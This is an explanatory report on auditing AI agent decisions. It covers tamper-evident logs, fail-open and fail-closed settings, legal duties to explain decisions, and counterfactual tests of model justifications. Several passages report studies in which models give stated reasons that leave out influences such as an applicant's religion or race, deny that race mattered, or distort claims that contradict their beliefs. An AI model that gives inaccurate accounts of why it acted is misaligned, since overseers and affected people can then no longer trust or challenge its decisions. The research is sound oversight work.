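Each entry needs the hash of the one before it, so the software has to add entries to a chain one at a time. On a single customer organisation's chain, Oathpost handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second while answering 99% of requests within half a second. The five repetitions ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 decisions a second. The median rate is about five million decisions a day, far more than most finance departments need. Each customer has a separate chain, and four chains at full load together completed about 3.1 times as many decisions as one.

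Asynchronous commit raised the median only from 58.5 to 59.6 decisions a second, well within the variation between repetitions. On this machine, a company that chose it would have risked losing records for almost no gain in speed. A slow database connection had a much larger effect. When Shaw added 50 milliseconds of delay in each direction, clients received about one decision a second.

#### Recorded does not mean executed

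The chain can still contain decisions that nobody acted on, such as the 4,548 that arrived after the client's two-second deadline. They made up 3.6% of all decisions, and nearly half came from runs in which the system's memory cache had failed and each lookup had to time out.

During one request in the 70 runs, the database saved an approval just before it crashed, but the decision service never received the confirmation and reported an error. Shaw concludes from the code that if the client had tried again after the restart, the chain would have gained a second approval for the same call. An investigator who added up approvals could then have counted 16,800 euros for a payment of 8,400.

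Shaw proposes that clients send their deadline with each request, so that the service can refuse to record a decision that comes too late. The tested version did not include this. In the meantime, the payment software should record each transfer under the same identifier as the decision, so that an investigator can match every approval with a transfer or find that there was none.

### Refusing to act, or acting with a marked gap

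When the software cannot write the record, a company can have it either block the agent's action (*fail-closed*) or let the action go ahead (*fail-open*). When Oathpost fails open, the client library saves a *gap marker* to a local file on disk before the call proceeds, and delivers it to the main log later. The marker shows that the call ran without a decision.

Shaw tested both settings with 17,810 calls, in normal runs and in runs where the database, the decision service or the cache crashed. Under the fail-closed setting, the library refused 364 calls, and none ran without a recorded approval. Under the fail-open setting, every call ran, and 168 left gap markers. For 65 of those, the service also recorded a decision after the library had stopped waiting, so separate counts of governed and ungoverned calls would both include them.

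Failing open without a marker can lose records silently. Shaw cites a language-model gateway whose first audit queue lost records this way in production. Shaw also cites Open Policy Agent, a policy engine whose decision log drops its oldest entries when its buffer is full.

The company should refuse the supplier payment if the log is broken. Under the costs assumed earlier, wrongly holding up the payment costs at most 400 euros, while a wrong payment costs 8,400 and would leave no record to investigate. The drawback is that a broken log stops every payment. In most of the faults Shaw studied, the system refused nearly all requests until the fault ended.

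Refusing is the worse choice for an agent that freezes stolen bank cards, because the card stays usable while the agent waits. The bank would do better to freeze the card and mark the gap in the record. A company therefore has to choose deliberately for each action. Oathpost fails open by default, so a payment agent whose owner never changed that setting would keep paying during an outage of the decision service and leave only gap markers in the record.

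### How long to keep the record, and what to leave out

A company that wants to answer a supplier's late-fee claim or a fraud inquiry needs to keep its own copy of the record for as long as such claims can arise, because the model provider may delete its copy much sooner. According to Darinor, OpenAI's API retains data for 30 days by default, and not at all for customers on zero-retention terms. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, and the example record in the *Template* has a seven-year retention label.

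The longer the payment department keeps the record, the more personal data it accumulates. The *Template* replaces the names of users and reviewers with codes and asks for a short summary of the request with little personal data. Personal data in free text is harder to control. If the supplier is a sole trader whose e-mail explains that she changed banks during a divorce, the model may repeat this in its justification, and the department then stores it for seven years. Instructions in the prompt can make this less likely. Software can search the text for names and account numbers, but it will not reliably recognise a remark about a divorce.

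Records of an agent's work can also reveal more than a list of actions would. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a person who asks an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview their employer must not learn about. The airline needs almost none of this information, but a log that traces the request from the user's intent to the booking could contain all of it.

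Sharif proposes storing hashes of inputs, outputs and reasoning instead of the text. A hash can prove that a document produced later is the original, but nobody can read the justification from the hash itself. The March version of the format includes a free-text field for a person's reason for overriding the agent, but the standard fields for the agent's decision include only a hash of its reasoning. A company that follows the format without keeping a separate copy of the reasoning would lose the justification.

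Deleting personal data from a hash chain is difficult because any change to an entry breaks the links after it. Sharif allows a *tombstone*, a record that replaces the deleted content and preserves the chain. A simpler approach is to store the text separately from the start and put only its hash in the chain. The company can then delete the sentence about the divorce, and the chain still passes verification. If the deleted text was short or predictable, someone could recover it by hashing likely guesses and comparing the results with the hash in the chain. To prevent this, the company can add a long random value to the text before hashing it, and delete that value along with the text.

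Some agents don't need such a detailed record. FINOS describes four levels of record-keeping. At the first, a company keeps only basic security logs and a written explanation of why they are enough. This suits low-stakes work that people check anyway, and cases where a leak would do more harm than a missing record. The second level preserves enough to reproduce what happened. At the third, the agent writes out its reasoning before each tool call, and the fourth adds tamper-evident storage and full context. FINOS recommends the fourth level for high-risk financial transactions and fully autonomous systems, so a payment agent that releases money on its own probably belongs there. FINOS also warns that a company cannot fully reach that level if the model's provider hides its reasoning, and says the company should document this limitation.

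### Standards for agent logs in late 2026

The IETF has no finished standard for these records yet. In May 2026, Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* requested an IETF session on a common format that would connect a user's intent, the authority passed to an agent and the resulting actions across several companies' systems. The IETF declined the request in July, but held a session under the same name at its San Francisco meeting in November. The agenda describes the session as a "birds of a feather" meeting, an exploratory discussion that can lead to a working group. The agenda set aside time for use cases, scope and a draft charter, and ruled out presentations of proposed formats. At the end of November there was still no working group.

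Individual proposals have meanwhile multiplied. Sharif's proposal had reached its eleventh revision by November. According to Shaw, that revision requires a record before any high-risk action and adds signed statements of completeness. The proposals also conflict. Shaw cites one that requires the software to save a record that an approval has been used before it releases the action, and another under which tools that only observe an agent should generally fail open, letting the agent continue if the tool fails.

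Other organisations are working on parts of the problem. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the foundation introduced TRACE, an open standard that provides hardware-attested evidence about running agents, in August. OpenTelemetry, a widely used set of conventions for software logs, has settled names for the details of a model call. Darinor notes that the OpenTelemetry fields for agent identity and for handoffs between agents are still experimental and have changed names between releases. For these fields, Darinor advises companies to use their own names and to store the format version with every record, so that readers can still interpret it after the names change.

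## What an auditor can establish from the record

Suppose an auditor receives 10,000 decision records covering a year of supplier payments. Software can sort and count fields whose values come from a fixed list, so the auditor can look for patterns that aren't visible in any single record.

Broken rules are the easiest to find. The payment policy requires a phone call after every change of bank details, so this database query should return nothing:

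```sql
SELECT payment_id, model_version, decision_time
FROM decisions
WHERE bank_details_changed = true
  AND phone_confirmed_after_change = false
  AND final_decision = 'approve';
```

Each row the query returns is a case of under-escalation, in which the agent approved a payment that the rules reserved for a person to approve. The first two conditions have to describe the file as it stood when the agent decided. If the auditor replaces the final decision with the proposed one, the query lists the payments that the model proposed to approve, including those that the policy floor stopped. If the floor works, the original query may return no rows and the modified one may return hundreds.

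The auditor should divide the number of failures by the number of payments to which the rule applied, not by all 10,000. Including the other payments would make failures look rarer than they are, as overall accuracy did in the onboarding study. If the phone rule applied to 500 payments and the agent never broke it, its failure rate on that rule for the year was exactly zero. This is weaker evidence about future payments, because an agent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6% could also have no failures in 500 cases.

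Typed fields allow other checks too.

| Question | What the software compares | What a mismatch may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Did a new model change the decisions? | rates of each decision before and after the change | the model decides differently, or the payments differ |
| Does the cited evidence exist? | each evidence pointer with the stored inputs | the model invented the entry or misnamed it |
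| Does the cited rule apply? | the rule's conditions with the stored facts | the stated reason is unsound |
| Does the reason fit the decision? | the reason code with the codes allowed for that decision | the record contradicts itself |
| Did a person examine the parked payments? | the time between opening a case and answering it | the reviewer approves by habit |

The last check needs more than a field marked "reviewed". The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists what counts as evidence of human oversight in its article *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. The list includes a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the trigger for stepping in and the route for escalating a case.

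Contradictions in free text are harder to find than mismatched codes. A company could have a second model read all 10,000 justifications, but when contradictions are rare, most of the records it flags may be false alarms. Suppose 100 justifications contradict their decisions, and the second model catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900. It would flag 288 records, and 198 of them would contain no contradiction. The auditor would still have to read all 288, but that is far fewer than 10,000.

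### A worked example with banks abroad

The auditor also wants to know whether the agent treats suppliers with foreign accounts differently. Suppose it has a milder version of the foreign-bank habit and parks some of these payments unnecessarily. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Payments | Domestic bank | Parked | Bank abroad | Parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New account, not confirmed | 200 | 200 (100%) | 300 | 300 (100%) |
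| No change of account | 7,800 | 234 (3%) | 1,700 | 306 (18%) |
| All | 8,000 | 434 (5.4%) | 2,000 | 606 (30.3%) |

The overall rates are nearly 25 points apart, but that comparison is unfair to the agent. Foreign suppliers in this example change accounts more often, and the policy requires the agent to park the payment each time. Among payments with no change of account, the gap is 15 points. Its standard error is

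√(0.03 × 0.97 / 7,800 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 1,700) ≈ 0.0095,

which gives a 95% margin of about 2 points either way. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the formula treats the payments as independent, and the margin would be wider if a few suppliers accounted for most of them. At the domestic rate, the agent would have parked 51 of the 1,700 foreign payments. It parked 306, and at 80 euros a review the extra 255 cost the company 20,400 euros.

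A finance manager reading one justification at a time would probably never notice this. The auditor has found a difference between two groups but doesn't know what causes it. The foreign invoices may be larger, or the suppliers newer. If the records include payment size and supplier age, the auditor can compare payments that roughly match on both, but cannot rule out a factor that nobody recorded.

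An auditor can also check the reason codes against the stored facts. If 200 of the 306 records cite BANK_DETAILS_UNCONFIRMED although the bank details never changed, the auditor can report that this reason is wrong without knowing the right one.

#### Comparing the justifications themselves

Two groups can get the same decisions but different explanations. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models a decision already made about a person and asked them only to explain it. The 80 scenarios covered hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk. Each had two versions that differed only in a detail, such as the person's name, that suggested a different sex, race, age or religion.

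The two explanations in a pair differed in length by about 30 words on average, with a median of 13.5. The differences were 5.9 times as large for Qwen3 32B as for Llama 3.3 70B. Telling two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain equally well to everyone, had no significant effect on style.

Veldanda reports that all eight measures of difference were statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the measures ignore which explanation was longer or warmer, and any two texts that differ at all score above zero. To show that one group gets worse explanations, an auditor has to keep the direction of each difference, as Veldanda does in a separate analysis. For the payments, the auditor could count how many justifications for domestic and foreign suppliers name a specific fact from the file, since suppliers who are told only that their payment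 "requires further verification" have less chance of correcting a mistake.

### What a free-text log allows

Without typed fields, the auditor would have 10,000 conversations and would first have to work out what the agent decided in each. A person or a model would have to sort them, and small errors in sorting distort the rates of rare decisions. If the agent parks 3% of payments and the sorter confuses park with approve in 3% of cases, the measured rate is

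0.03 × 0.97 + 0.97 × 0.03 ≈ 5.8%,

almost twice the true one. If the sorter makes more mistakes with invoices in foreign languages, it will also create a difference between domestic and foreign suppliers that does not exist.

Free text has the advantage that it can contain reasons nobody thought to list. An auditor who searches the justifications for "abroad" might find a dozen in which the agent mentions the foreign bank. It is therefore worth keeping the typed fields for counting and the text for finding other reasons to count.

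### Running a stored case again

An auditor who doubts a decision can *replay* it, which means sending the stored inputs to the model again and comparing the results. The replay has to use the inputs saved on Monday, because by Wednesday the supplier's file contained the phone confirmation.

Identical inputs can still produce different results. The choice of tokens is partly random, so a model that gives "park" a probability of 0.9 will choose something else in about one run in ten. Developers can reduce this randomness by always taking the most likely token, but small differences remain because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A provider's servers may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they are handling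 at once. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

The provider may also have retired the model, changed it under the same name or altered the text it adds to prompts. An auditor can detect some of these changes from the version fields in the record, but not those the provider never announced.

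A single replay therefore proves little. If it produces "approve" where the record has "park", the original decision may still have been right and the record may be intact. A hundred replays are more useful. If the agent parks the payment 60 times and approves it 40 times, the decision was close to a coin toss, and a company would probably want a person to see such cases. If it parks the payment every time, the true rate of other answers is probably below about 3%.

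Replay is also the better way to measure the effect of a new model, because the payments stay the same. The auditor should first run the old model twice on the same cases to see how often its decisions change. If they change in 2% of cases and the new model's decisions differ from the old one's in 5%, only the excess over 2% needs explaining.

An unchanged result does not confirm the justification. An agent with the foreign-bank habit would park the 8,400-euro payment in every replay, because the stored inputs always include the foreign account. The justifications may vary more than the decisions. Suppose 20 replays all end in "park", but 12 cite the missing phone call and 8 cite the size of the invoice. Each reason may have contributed in the runs that cited it, but the agent evidently did not need either one to reach "park". To learn what it did need, the auditor would have to change a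 fact in the file and run the case again.

### Three claims an auditor might make

An auditor's report on the 8,400-euro payment could make claims of very different strength.

| Claim | What the auditor can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent parked the payment on Monday. | the decision field and the time | nothing, if the record is complete and unaltered |
| The stated reason supports parking it. | the stored file and the policy in force that day | whether the file was true, and how to read a vague rule |
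| The agent parked it because nobody had confirmed the account. | patterns across many records, and replays | what caused this decision |

An auditor can establish from the record what the model proposed, what the floor required and which of the two determined the decision, but not whether the money was transferred.

The record provides most of the evidence for whether the stated reason supports the decision, because an auditor can compare the reason with the stored file and policy without knowing anything about the model. The conclusion is weaker if the file was false, or if the policy is so vague that two careful auditors could disagree about what it means.

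An auditor cannot establish from the record why the model chose "park". Only the justification field gives a reason, and the model wrote it. Patterns across the 10,000 records can make a cause more or less likely, as the gap between domestic and foreign suppliers does, but they describe the agent's general behaviour. An agent that parks too many foreign payments may still have parked this one because of the missing call.

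FINOS makes a similar distinction in its guidance for banks. The second level of record-keeping in that guidance covers what happened but not why. The third level adds the agent's written reasoning, but this is also the model's own account, so it gives an auditor more stated reasons without establishing what caused the decision.

The cause is easier to establish when ordinary code made the final decision. If the model proposes "approve" and the policy floor changes it to "park", the rule on changed bank details caused the final decision, and anyone can confirm this by rerunning the code. If the model proposes "park" and the floor is also "park", the payment would have stopped whatever the model wrote. The model's reasons are still unknown, but they matter less to the supplier. A company that expects to explain certain decisions therefore has a good reason to put the deciding rules in code.

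### What the law requires

Companies may have a legal duty to keep such records or to explain a decision to the person it affects, but few of these duties cover an ordinary supplier payment. The company is still responsible for what its agent does, and Neely reports that an Australian parliamentary committee recommended in November 2026 that the law be able to hold people and companies accountable for tasks they give to agents. The duties to give reasons are easier to see when a bank uses the same kind of agent to decide on loan applications from individuals and the agent refuses one.

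#### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest rules on *high-risk* systems, which include those that assess an individual's creditworthiness. Article 12, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and supervise its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use. Companies decide what to log for all other high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide to these rules, notes that the Act does not specify what data to record.

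Providers and *deployers* (the organisations that use a system) must both keep the logs for at least six months. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a European Commission page with the Act's text, deployers must keep the logs under their control, and financial institutions must keep them with the documents that financial law already requires.

None of this is binding yet. The logging rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system on the market before the relevant date will be exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even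 without such a change. The bank's loan agent could therefore stay outside the rules for years if the bank does not significantly change its design.

A model's own justification would not satisfy Article 12, which concerns the automatic recording of events. The article does not mention reasons, so a log without any justification might comply. FINOS reads it more strictly and considers the second of its own record-keeping levels, which covers inputs, tool calls and final decisions, insufficient for high-risk systems. The text of Article 12 does not clearly support this. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* also argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI work together, but its reason is that many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody exercised. The record of a parked application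 would then need to show what the reviewer saw and was allowed to change, which the model's justification cannot supply.

#### The right to an explanation under the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the deployer must then clearly explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

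*Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, points out that Annex III covers credit assessments but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The refused loan applicant would be covered, but not the supplier waiting for 8,400 euros, because paying invoices is not on the list.

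It is uncertain whether anyone can use this right, set out in Article 86 of the AI Act, in December 2026. According to White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the postponement covers only Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Chapter III, and according to slides the Council of the EU published while the postponement was still a proposal, no system is high-risk until those rules apply. On that reading, Article 86 is in force but covers nobody until December 2027. The opposite reading, that a system is covered simply because Annex III lists it, is harder to defend, since Article 86 requires the system to be high-risk as well as listed.

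A bank could not meet this duty by forwarding the model's justification. The model cannot describe its own role, because it has no information on whether a policy floor changed its proposal or an employee reviewed the case. The bank can get that information from the fields its software wrote. The justification is more useful for explaining the main elements of the decision, if somebody checks it against the file. But the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, say that the explanation should help people exercise their rights, and *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, says that it must let them challenge decisions effectively. An applicant who is told that her income is too low will send in payslips, which will not help if the agent actually refused her because of her address.

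#### The logic of automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An academic opinion piece published by AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 will therefore have limited effect alongside the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is fully in force. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects.

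The Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted these conditions broadly. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender's choice depends heavily on the score (Wendehorst and Dorffner). A bank therefore cannot always avoid the duty by having an employee make the final decision.

In its Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment of 27 February 2025, the court explained what information people must get about automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy enough. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not meet that requirement, but telling her how far different personal data would have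 led to a different result might. If the company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or the competent court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

A model's justification easily meets the requirement to be concise and intelligible. It is harder to show that it faithfully describes what was "actually applied", because the bank's only evidence of that is the model's own text. The court's suggestion about different data offers a way around this problem. The bank can change the applicant's income in the stored case, rerun the agent repeatedly and tell her what happened. That result would not depend on the model's description of itself.

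The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but they were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case.

#### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law is the most specific about reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant the specific reasons or explain how to request them. The notice is generally due within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The lender must give the principal reasons, and cannot say only that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or reach a qualifying score. A justification such as "the request requires further verification" would not be specific enough either.

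A better-written justification could look exactly like a lawful notice without being one, because the official commentary on Regulation B requires the stated reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the agent writes "insufficient income" but refused the applicant for another reason, the notice is wrong even if her income was too low for the loan.

Reason codes do not solve this problem. Regulation B includes sample forms that list common reasons, but under the regulation, ticking the closest one is not enough if the factor the lender actually used is missing. A model under constrained decoding picks the closest code when its reason is not on the list. A lender can meet the requirement more safely by using written rules or a scoring formula to decide refusals. It can then calculate which factors counted against the applicant and use the model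 only to put them into plain words.

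## Testing a justification by changing the case

An auditor can learn more about why the agent parked the 8,400-euro payment by changing one fact in the stored file and running the agent again. If the decision changes, that fact influenced it, and the auditor can check whether the justification mentioned the fact. Researchers call this a *counterfactual test* because it shows what the agent would have decided if the case had been different.

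The justification cites the changed bank details and the missing phone confirmation. Suppose two agents each wrote it. One follows the payment policy, and the other parks every payment to a bank abroad and approves the rest.

| Version of the file | Agent that follows the policy | Agent with the foreign-bank habit |
|---|---|---|
| original | park | park |
| phone confirmation added | approve | park |
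| bank details unchanged for years | approve | park |
| both accounts at domestic banks | park | approve |
| delivery note renumbered | park | park |

Adding the phone confirmation removes the stated reason for parking. The agent with the habit still parks the payment, so something else must be enough to stop it, and moving the accounts to domestic banks shows that foreign accounts are enough. Renumbering the delivery note is a *control*, a change that should not affect the decision. If it does, the agent is reacting to edits in general, and the other results are weak evidence of why it parked the payment.

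The auditor has to compare the decisions the model proposed, not the final ones. If both accounts were at domestic banks and there had been no phone call, the policy floor would change the second agent's "approve" to "park" and hide the difference.

The edited file also has to be consistent. A domestic account needs a domestic account number and bank name, and the supplier's e-mail and the list of earlier payments have to match. Otherwise the agent may park the payment because the file contradicts itself.

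Each version needs many runs, since a single replay proves little. *From Plausible to Actionable* gives the same warning about tests of faithfulness. If the agent parks the original in 49 of 50 runs and the domestic version in 31 of 50, changing the bank's country lowered the park rate by 36 percentage points, but one run of each version could easily have ended in "park" both times.

### Planted cues

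Early versions of this test looked at the reasoning that models write before they answer. As Veldanda recounts, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often gave stereotyped answers to questions about people and supported them with reasoning that never mentioned the stereotyped feature. Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, corrupted the reasoning instead of changing the question, then checked whether the answer changed. If it stayed the same, it probably did not depend on the reasoning. The degree of dependence varied by task and model, and was often lower in larger models.

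In 2025, two groups, Chua and Evans and Chen, Benton and colleagues, separately tested newer models that reason at length. Both hid cues in the questions and checked whether models that followed a cue reported doing so. Chen's group concluded in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that the models did not always report it.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out that such tests stop working as models improve. Newer models follow planted cues less often, and when a cue does not change the answer, the test cannot show whether the model would have admitted following it.

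### Influences that the reasons leave out

Researchers can avoid this problem by varying details that real cases already contain. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. One language model read a few of the applications and suggested details that might affect the outcome, such as the applicant's name or tone. Software then produced two versions of each application that differed in one detail, and seven models decided on both versions.

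The method works with pairs that get different decisions. Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 such pairs of payments, one version with a foreign account and one with a domestic account. The agent parks only the foreign version in 60 pairs and only the domestic version in 20. The effect is (60 − 20) / 1,000, or 4 percentage points. *McNemar's test* checks whether 60 against 20 could be chance by calculating

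(60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20,

and chance would produce a value that high less than once in 100,000 times. The auditor then reads the justifications in those 80 pairs. Under the rule that Arcuschin and colleagues used, the bank's country counts as an unmentioned influence if the justifications cite it as a reason in at most 30% of them.

Every one of the seven models had at least one unmentioned influence. These are some of the larger ones:

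| Model and task | Detail | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | majority rather than minority religion | down 3.7 points |
| Gemma 3 27B, loans | formal tone | up 4.4 points |
| Gemma 3 27B, loans | signs of proficiency in English | up 4.8 points |
| QwQ-32B, hiring | ability to speak Spanish | up 4.0 points |
| QwQ-32B, admissions | female rather than male applicant | up 6.0 points |
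| Gemma 3 12B, admissions | white-sounding name | down 5.8 points |

All the unmentioned effects of gender favoured women, and all those of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair, and warn that the direction of these effects may partly reflect other features of the applications.

One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. Its explanation for the rejection was that the applicant's debts were too high for the income, and its explanation for the approval was that good creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Either explanation would satisfy a reader who saw only one application. A lender that copied the first into a refusal notice would leave out a factor that changed the decision.

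Long reasoning did not make the models more likely to mention such influences. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason, had as many unmentioned influences on its loan decisions as a similar model without that training. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models did. It mentioned one race-related detail in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But the method counts a detail as mentioned even when the model dismisses it as irrelevant, so a model can pass the test while denying an influence that affected its decision.

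To check that the method works, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour certain applicants without saying so. The method detected 34 of 40 such preferences. The automatic check for mentions agreed with human readers 84% of the time, and its mistakes were mostly missed omissions. Since the method also discards weak or doubtful effects, it probably missed other unmentioned influences on the models.

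Something similar can happen to the evidence an agent reports. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed in only one claim, which agreed with what models believe in one version and contradicted it in the other. They asked models only to summarise each document. Every model reported the claims that contradicted its beliefs less faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Some summaries stated the opposite of the source without any warning.

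Asking for step-by-step reasoning made this worse in the larger models, and for Llama 3.1 70B the gap grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points. When GPT-4o changed a claim, its reasoning usually discussed the structure or style of the summary and never whether the claim was true. The study did not cover decisions, and a supplier's e-mail about a new bank account is unlikely to contradict anything a model learned in training. Still, an auditor should check the evidence field against the stored documents before using that field to judge the justification.

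### Supplying the fact that was missing

A justification that names something missing is easy to test, because an experimenter can add the missing thing. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) did this with small open models that had to choose between short profiles of films or people.

One question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama 3.1 8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru* from six options. Its stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* was that the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added to that profile that the director died in 2010, and the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. The addition was false, but that did not matter because the model's stated reason was only that the information was missing.

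A switch like this could also happen because any new sentence draws attention to a profile. Rastogi therefore ran each question again with an irrelevant sentence of similar length in the same place. For the film, the irrelevant sentence was about a season of Chilean football, and the model kept its original choice. Rastogi also added each of the two sentences to the profile of another candidate, which the model had not mentioned. In a final run with no edits, the model repeated its choice.

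The largest of three experiments used 1,264 questions in three parts. In the first part, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters chose from four options per question. On 25 questions the model switched to the rejected candidate only when Rastogi supplied the missing fact, and on 7 it switched only with the irrelevant sentence. Dividing 25 by 7 gives an *odds ratio* of 3.57, where 1 would mean that the two sentences worked equally well. The second part used three other models, and the third used the original models with six options.

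| Comparison | First three models, four options | Three other models, four options | First three models, six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| missing fact against irrelevant sentence, rejected candidate | 3.57* | 1.67 | 2.13 |
| missing fact against irrelevant sentence, unmentioned candidate | 2.83 | 3.25 | 4.40* |
| missing fact, rejected against unmentioned candidate | 1.89 | 0.83 | 2.04* |
| irrelevant sentence, rejected against unmentioned candidate | 2.11 | 1.22 | 4.00* |

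An asterisk marks results that remain statistically significant after correction for twelve comparisons. The result of 3.57 also holds when any one of the three models is left out. The effect was not significant in the other two parts, though it was in the same direction in both, and they may have had too few questions to detect an effect of that size. In an earlier experiment with 295 questions, a similar effect came mostly from one Qwen model.

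Even in the first part, the effect was small. The missing fact outperformed the irrelevant sentence by 18 questions out of about 380, or just under 5%. The added sentences also read less naturally than the text around them, and the relevant and irrelevant ones differed in how naturally they read. Among the third of questions where this difference was smallest, the odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant.

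Rastogi's most reliable result was that, with six options, an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when it was in the profile of the rejected candidate the model mentioned than when it was in the profile of a candidate the model didn't mention. The rejected candidate is usually the model's second choice, so a small change to its profile may be enough to change the decision. Without testing irrelevant sentences, Rastogi would have attributed some of this effect to the stated reasons.

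In a pilot with three models and 40 questions, about 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because they cited a fact as missing that was in the profile. A payments agent making the same error would write that nobody had confirmed the account when the file contained the confirmation. Software can catch this error without running the model again. When Rastogi asked the models in the pilot for a reason, the share of answers that named a flaw in a rejected candidate rose from 20.8% to 72.5%, while accuracy stayed at about 68%.

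Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether a stated reason caused the original decision. The six models had 3 to 14 billion parameters and came from only about three independent families, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that a company would probably use for payments.

An auditor can use the same design with larger models. One version of the file would contain a note that finance confirmed the account by phone, and another would contain a note of the same length, in the same place, that the supplier has moved to a new office. If the agent approves the payment in both versions, the phone confirmation did not determine its decision.

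### The same reason for different answers

If a model gives the same reason for very different answers, something besides that reason must have affected them. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, found this in a game with coloured chips. A model had to guess which of two urns a chip came from, with help from a person who reported the colour of another chip. The model rated the person's reliability from 0 to 1, where 0.5 makes the report worthless, and explained the rating in two or three sentences. The models did not know that the reports were true 80% of the time.

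Arnold and colleagues varied only the description of the person, over 6,600 sessions with ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The most common justification, that the model had no track record for the person, appeared with ratings from 0.5 to 1.0. For example, an OpenAI model chose 0.5 for a Black male professor, citing no independent information about his honesty, while Claude Opus 5 chose 0.9 for a white participant, citing no track record.

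Those two ratings came from different models, so they do not show that either model was inconsistent. Sessions with a single model provide stronger evidence. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that it had no track record, it set the rating to 0.5 in only 13% to 35% of cases, depending on the configuration. Something other than the stated reason must have separated those cases from the rest.

Sometimes the description of the person affected the rating. With high reasoning effort, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna treated the report as worthless in 46% of sessions when the person was Black and 9% when the person was white. It did so in 67% of sessions when the person was Indigenous, but only 3% of the justifications in those sessions cited identity. Some justifications in the study included a statement that race played no part in the rating, although changing the race changed how often the model dismissed the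 report.

Arnold and colleagues' results do not quite support their inference that the written reasoning is a rationalisation unrelated to the number. Having no track record may have contributed to every rating without determining any of them, just as a missing phone call may contribute to a decision to park a payment without being enough on its own.

#### Ratings that change with the wording

Some schemas also require a model to report on itself, for example with a confidence level. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tests whether such a report stays the same when only the wording around it changes. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. With each tool call, they had to rate their strain from 1 to 7 in a required field. Szeider treats the rating purely as output and does not claim that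 the models feel anything.

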